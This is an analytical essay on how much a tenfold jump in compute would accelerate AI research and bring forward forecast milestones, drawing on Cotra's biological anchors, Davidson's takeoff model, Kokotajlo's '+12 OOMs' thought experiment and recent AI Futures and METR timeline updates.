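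Before the first milestone, extra chips mostly help human researchers. Based on interviews and surveys, the model's developers estimate that ten times the experiment compute would currently raise research effort about 2.5-fold, equivalent to a λ of 0.4. With β = 0.8, a tenfold jump would then speed up progress 4.6-fold in the long run. Simulated cuts in compute also have a slightly weaker effect at this stage, with a median slowdown of about 5 times instead of 6 if the cut comes two years before the Automated Coder.

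Once AI does the research, the same chips run both the experiments and the researchers. If ten times the chips meant ten times as many of both, and ten times the research effort, λ would be 1. The formula would then give N = k for any value of β, so progress would be proportional to compute.

In an online discussion, one participant expected that ten times the compute would make progress about 8 times as fast once AI had fully automated research. With β = 0.8, that corresponds to a λ of 0.83. Another participant, who had helped build a simulation of automated research, estimated that tripling training compute would double the pace, or could triple it if the extra chips were also used to run more AI researchers.

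The second participant's first estimate was much lower because it left out the effect of compute on research itself. More chips also make automated researchers more productive, so the benefit of compute growth should increase with the pace of software progress. The first estimate treated that benefit as fixed: if compute growth accounts for half of AI progress, it adds half a year's worth of progress each year. When automated research already delivers four years' progress in one, continued compute growth would then raise the total only to four and a half.

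The AI Futures Model implies a less than proportional response. It assumes that experiments have diminishing returns even when researchers are unlimited, so ten times the experiment compute raises research effort only about 4.5-fold. With β = 0.8, that gives a speed-up of 6.4. Much of the difference between 6 and 8 therefore depends on whether automated researchers would learn nearly ten times as much from ten times the experiments. That would be surprising, because ten identical teams would often discover the same things, and each would start with the most promising experiments.

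Automated research might also depend less on compute than either view assumes. One of the model's developers expects companies with vast amounts of AI labour to move towards research that needs fewer experiments, a shift the model leaves out. Extra chips would then matter less.

The pace of progress also depends on which work AI automates. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which training requires two processes and AI can improve only one of them. If each uses half the compute, reducing one's use to zero only doubles overall efficiency. Programs that already use chips at 50% of their maximum efficiency also can't improve more than twofold. With limits like these, AI research could speed up for a while and then stall. Ten times the chips would bring it to the same limit sooner, though the extra training compute would still help after that.

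Automation also makes software respond more to a jump in compute in the long run, because better software makes the AIs doing the research more productive. The return to research, r, equals λ/β in the equation above. Before automation, a tenfold jump eventually improves software by a factor of 10^r, provided compute keeps growing afterwards. After automation, the factor becomes 10^(r/(1−r)) if research effort grows in proportion to both software efficiency and compute.

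| r | Eventual software gain before automation | Eventual software gain after automation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2-fold | 10-fold |
| 0.75 | 5.6-fold | 1,000-fold |
| 1 or more | At least 10-fold | Software accelerates without more chips |

These figures are upper estimates because they assume that experiments never become a bottleneck. The larger gains also don't put the developer further ahead in time. If r is 0.75 and compute grows fivefold a year, software after automation improves 125-fold a year without any jump, so a thousandfold gain again equals 1.4 years of progress.

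If r is above 1, that rule no longer holds, because progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed number of chips. Davidson and Houlden simulate this case in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, holding compute constant and keeping AI labour proportional to the level of software. More chips would make the acceleration faster, but might not take it much further. In the online discussion, the participant with the simulation gave the example of ten years' progress happening in 6 months instead of 12. By then, software improvements would be getting harder to find and r would have fallen below 1, so the second 6 months might add only about one more year's progress.

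A jump could make more difference if progress had already stopped accelerating. In some of the AI Futures Model's simulations, progress slows after automation but before AI becomes superintelligent (much better than the best people at virtually every cognitive task), and reaching that level takes more compute. A developer in that position would have plenty of capable AI researchers but too few chips for their experiments, so a tenfold increase would help it much more than it would help a developer whose human staff were already short of ideas.

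## How far a jump in compute would bring forward advanced AI

How much sooner a milestone arrives after a jump in compute depends on how much more effective compute it needs and how fast compute would have grown without the jump. If a developer's compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold jump brings a milestone forward by at most about 1.4 years, however distant the milestone is. If growth would otherwise slow to 1.5-fold a year, the limit rises to almost six years. These estimates assume that more compute is enough to reach the milestone. If human-level AI needs an idea nobody has had yet, extra chips may do little except allow more experiments.

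### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative AI with the methods of the time. "Transformative" means changing the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Nobody had built such a system, so she took her reference points from biology. One was the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up. Another was the computation performed over the course of evolution to produce that brain, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. She combined her reference points into a probability distribution with a median of about 10³⁵ FLOP.

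Cotra then forecast when somebody could afford that much compute, given cheaper chips, higher spending and better algorithms. Her median was 2050, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040. In her framework, a tenfold jump in compute narrows the gap by one order of magnitude, which brings the date forward by the time that progress would otherwise have taken.

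### Davidson's takeoff model

Tom Davidson's 2023 report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, kept the requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP and added the effect of AI on its own development. In the blog Astral Codex Ten's account of the report, impressive AI attracts investment, which pays for larger training runs, and AI also takes over part of the research.

The central quantity is the gap in effective compute between an AI that could do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, and one that could do them all. The largest models of the time had used about 10²⁴ FLOP, 11 orders of magnitude less than the requirement for doing all jobs. They seemed far from doing 20% of jobs, so Davidson set the upper end of the gap at 9 orders of magnitude. He based the lower end on the fact that people of very different ability have brains of similar size, which suggests a gap of 1 order of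 magnitude or less. His distribution runs from 1 to 9 and peaks around 4.

Davidson used an example to explain why he expected AI to cross this gap quickly. Suppose 20,000 researchers double software efficiency every two years, so each doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. By the time AI matches people, ideas might be 100 times harder to find, so a doubling would take 4 million researcher-years. But chips that can train such an AI with 10³² FLOP in four months can run 100 million copies of it on a tenth of their capacity. Those copies would finish the next doubling in about two weeks, which Davidson rounded to a month.

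This assumes the copies can work in parallel without waiting for experiments. Davidson's full model allows for bottlenecks with a ρ of −0.5, which is more severe than the −0.2 to 0 he now favours for AI research. In his median scenario, AI still goes from 20% to 100% of jobs in about three years, reaches 100% in 2043 and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. Four orders of magnitude in three years is one every nine months, so a tenfold jump during that period would bring full automation forward by less than a year.

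Both models share a weakness in putting every AI on a single scale of effective compute and assuming that capability follows. Researchers at MIRI think a new kind of AI could work so much better than deep learning that the estimates of required compute would stop mattering. Astral Codex Ten raises a different concern, that Davidson's model has sixteen main parameters and about fifty others, most of them educated guesses, which a forecaster can keep adjusting until the date looks reasonable. The date is sensitive to the compute requirement. The acceleration near the end is harder to remove by changing the parameters, though a conservative choice does remove it.

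### A trillion times more compute

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) asked what people could build with a fixed amount of compute, rather than how much compute a fixed goal would take, as Cotra had. (OOM stands for order of magnitude.) In his thought experiment, a "Compute Fairy" visits Earth in 2016 and makes every computer a trillion times faster, with memory and bandwidth to match. Large projects that would have used 10²³ FLOP, such as GPT-3 or DeepMind's StarCraft player AlphaStar, can then use 10³⁵.

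Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, described five things that developers might build over the following five years:

| System | How it would use the compute |
|---|---|
| OmegaStar | A game-playing network like AlphaStar but as large as a human brain. It trains on 30,000 video games, then on text, images, video and conversations with billions of people |
| Amp(GPT-7) | A language model with 10¹⁷ parameters trained on 10¹⁷ data points. Many copies divide up tasks and check each other's work, and the best-performing arrangements survive into the next round |
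| Crystal Nights | A planet-sized simulated world in which minds evolve |
| Skunkworks | Engineering software that spends a million times more compute on simulating designs and tests 1,000 variations of each over 1,000 generations |
| Neuromorph | Detailed simulations of a scanned human brain, with random guesses for whatever the scan misses |

He roughly estimated whether each would fit the budget. Neuromorph needs about 10¹⁷ operations a second to simulate a brain's neurons, or 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a simulated year. Developers could run 100,000 brains for a year each, keep the most promising settings and repeat this 100,000 times, using about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP in total. Crystal Nights fits only if the search is a million times more efficient than evolution. Training GPT-7 takes 6 × 10³⁴ FLOP, but the later rounds of selection stay near 10³⁵ FLOP only if each call to the model produces a single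 token, which is far too little to be useful.

Kokotajlo then asked how likely it was that at least one such project would produce transformative AI within the five years. He said 90%, and 99% if he ignored other people's opinions. Cotra's distribution implies about 50%. He estimates that someone who accepts her other assumptions but answers 80% should expect transformative AI around 2040 instead of 2050.

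After talking to people who gave lower answers, he described how a trillion-fold increase in compute might not be enough. Scaling laws could stop holding, as they arguably did for LSTMs. He put perhaps a 20% chance on this happening early enough to affect forecasts. GPT-7 would then probably fail, and OmegaStar might too, but the other three depend less on those laws.

Readers raised more specific objections. One put the chance of success at 70% and mainly doubted that researchers could adapt their methods to so much compute in five years. An engineer pointed out that in his field good measurements, such as of how fuel sloshes in zero gravity, are often scarcer than computation, so Skunkworks would have little to check its simulations against. Neuromorph drew the most doubt. Simulating and evolving a worm with 302 neurons in this way would take only a few dollars' worth of compute, yet nobody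 seemed to have made a convincing simulation. Kokotajlo also thought Neuromorph the least likely of the five to work.

Even if 12 orders of magnitude more compute would be enough, 6 might not be. Kokotajlo argued that nobody knows enough to put most of the probability on the requirement falling between 11 and 12, so anyone confident that 12 is enough should also take 6 seriously. A critic replied that a plan that works with a trillion dollars is no evidence of what a million would buy. The critic has a point about the five systems, which mostly use brute force and would be hopeless with a millionth of the compute. But Kokotajlo's argument is about how uncertain people should be, and it would hold without those systems.

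### How much of the trillion-fold increase has arrived

In orders of magnitude of raw compute, developers have covered less than a third of the range from 10²³ to 10³⁵ FLOP. Grok 4 was trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 3.7 orders of magnitude above the bottom of that range and 8.3 below the top. At fivefold growth a year, reaching the top would take about 12 years.

Counting software progress changes the answer a lot. The next table adds five years of it, from mid-2020 to Grok 4's release in July 2025, at several published rates.

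| Growth in software efficiency | Orders of magnitude from software | Total covered | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 0 | 3.7 | 8.3 |
| 3-fold a year | 2.4 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| 10-fold a year | 5.0 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 50-fold a year | 8.5 | 12.2 | None |

The last row uses the top of Anson Ho's 80% range. If that figure were right, the equivalent of a trillion-fold increase would already have been available in 2025. That would be hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo's 90%, although he allowed five years to use the increase.

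It makes sense to count software progress, because Kokotajlo's question and Cotra's requirement both assume the methods of 2020. But the published rates mostly describe how much less compute developers need to reach results that language models have already achieved. Cunningham and colleagues note that their own simple measure, the cost of matching GPT-2, leaves out practical skills and dependence on scale. Software progress could therefore reduce the compute needed for human-level AI by much more or much less than the published rates suggest. The gains also don't apply to everything on Kokotajlo's list. For example, better training text for chatbots doesn't reduce the compute needed to simulate a neuron or a planet.

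For these reasons, the raw figure probably understates developers' progress, and a figure like 8.7 could easily overstate it. The AI Futures Project's own model relies on effective compute, but the group wrote in August 2026 that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

A tenfold jump in compute immediately provides one of the orders of magnitude still needed for advanced AI. Without the jump, that increase would have taken 17 months if only raw compute counts, 10 months if software also improves threefold a year, or 7 months if software improves tenfold a year. If software progress responds to compute, faster research after the jump would bring advanced AI forward further.

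### What a tenfold jump does to current forecasts

Newer forecasts rely less on biology. The AI Futures Project extrapolates recent trends to estimate the effective compute needed for its Automated Coder milestone. AI reaches that milestone when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

The project's August update gives a simple version. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was doubling the speed of engineers at AI companies, a gain of 1 times their speed without it. He expected the gain to double every five months and the milestone to arrive at a 20-fold speed-up, a gain of 19. That takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which puts the milestone in May 2028. Separate extrapolations from revenue and from METR's time horizons produced similar dates. Kokotajlo found the agreement encouraging, though he chose the main inputs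 to all three.

The forecasts have moved quickly. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. That milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

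The main reason for the change was a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's AI progress was about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI had probably caused about 80% of the acceleration. Kokotajlo's model had put the chance of an AI-driven speed-up this large by November at less than 4%.

The public forecasting site Metaculus has somewhat later dates. In July 2026, it listed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system".

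The next table shows how these forecasts would change if a developer whose compute would otherwise grow fivefold a year got a tenfold jump at the start of 2027. On the illustrative path from the previous section, a milestone six months away would arrive after one month, and one 18 months away would arrive after six.

| Milestone and forecast | Date without the jump | Date with it | Months gained |
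|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI Researcher, one of AI Futures' simple extrapolations | July 2027 | February 2027 | 5 |
| Automated Coder, Kokotajlo in April | Mid-2028 | Mid-2027 | 12 |
| Weakly general AI, Metaculus | August 2028 | August 2027 | 12 |
| Automated Coder, Lifland in April | Mid-2030 | Early 2029 | 16 |
| First general AI system, Metaculus | October 2032 | May 2031 | 17 |

The first row is optimistic, because a developer could hardly connect the chips and train a new model in a month. Better software helps only once somebody has trained a model with it, so the AI Futures model now simulates the leading developer's training run. This change made its takeoff somewhat slower. The April medians are out of date, but they show that a jump saves more time when automated research is further away. A jump can't save more time than remains, so people who expect automated research in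 2027 should expect it to save the least time, though even a few months could matter a great deal for them.

The jump also saves less time at first if AI research has already sped up progress. If a tenfold increase in effective compute used to take 10 months and now takes 5, getting that increase all at once saves only 5 months, before research speeds up further. The size of that further speedup depends on whether chips limit automated research. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says that Anthropic redacted the part of METR's report that analysed possible bottlenecks.

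Not everyone accepts the 2027 dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the same blogger, thezvi, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher that year somewhat below 50%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how staff at OpenAI and Google work with AI to argue that it handles much shorter tasks in real research than on benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, the length of the tasks it could do inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply. If Naam is right, the gap is larger than these forecasts assume, and a jump in compute that raises benchmark scores might do much less for real work.

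### The chance that growth triples

Only a very large one-off jump in compute would change the pace of progress for years. In the pilot survey mentioned earlier, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute defined tripled growth as effective compute growing as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The 8 experts gave this a median probability of 20%, and the 10 superforecasters gave it 8%.

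With the previous section's illustrative values, effective compute grows by about 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, or 7.3 in six years. In the two years after a tenfold jump, it would grow by about 4.1 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 without the jump. Growth over those two years would average 1.7 times the normal pace, well short of the threshold of three times. Reaching that threshold through chips alone would take a nearly thousandfold jump.

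Both the experts and the superforecasters also thought a large acceleration in physical compute was unlikely, and considered post-training the most likely source of faster growth. Assuming AI outperformed people on month-long, open-ended research projects, their median forecasts were close, at 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters. This agreement makes such projects useful to test. METR calls the results only suggestive, because the sample was small and participants' answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude. The participants also answered more than a year before METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled.

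### If compute growth slows

A jump saves more time when growth is slow, because it replaces more years of ordinary growth:

| Growth in compute without the jump | Eventual time gained from a tenfold jump |
|---|---|
| 5-fold a year | 1.4 years |
| 2.5-fold a year | 2.5 years |
| 1.5-fold a year | 5.7 years |
| 1.2-fold a year | 12.6 years |

If compute stopped growing altogether, the difference would be even larger. With the illustrative values, the developer would reach a thousandfold gain in effective compute about 16 years sooner.

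Epoch AI's *AI 2030* argues that growth in training compute, investment and power can continue until 2030. It says the trend would most plausibly break because of a change in how society coordinates AI development, such as investors losing confidence. Cunningham and colleagues warn that power, capital or the growth of the wider economy may eventually limit compute.

This matters most for people with distant forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, gives a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. The panel's demanding definition requires AI to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

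Compute can't keep growing fivefold a year until 2050, since that would multiply it by about 10¹⁶ from 2027. If it grew 1.5-fold a year on average, a tenfold jump in 2027 could bring the experts' median forecast forward from 2050 to about 2044. But this assumes the experts expect a long wait because compute is scarce, and many may have other reasons.

### If scaling current methods doesn't lead there

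Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, the French outlet Alliancy reported in September 2026. If he's right, a larger training run would produce better language models, and perhaps a great deal of economic change, but it would not reach any milestone that requires a new idea.

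A jump could still help researchers look for that idea. AI Futures expects ten times the experiment compute to raise research effort 2.5-fold. If that applied to this search, a discovery that would have taken ten years would take four, assuming neither compute nor staff would otherwise have grown. If compute would have grown fivefold a year anyway, the jump would again save at most 1.4 years.

That is probably generous, since the extra chips would help only if developers used them to try unfamiliar ideas. Labs short of compute tend to favour work that could improve their next model, and they might use the chips to train a bigger one instead. One reader of Kokotajlo's thought experiment similarly argued that so much compute would be more useful for automated searches for new designs than for larger versions of existing networks.

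The search might also need very little compute, as it did for the Transformer, which the field had gone without for years mainly because nobody had thought of it. If the next such idea takes as little compute to test, a jump in compute would hardly affect when someone finds it, but would let developers scale it up at once on chips they already had.
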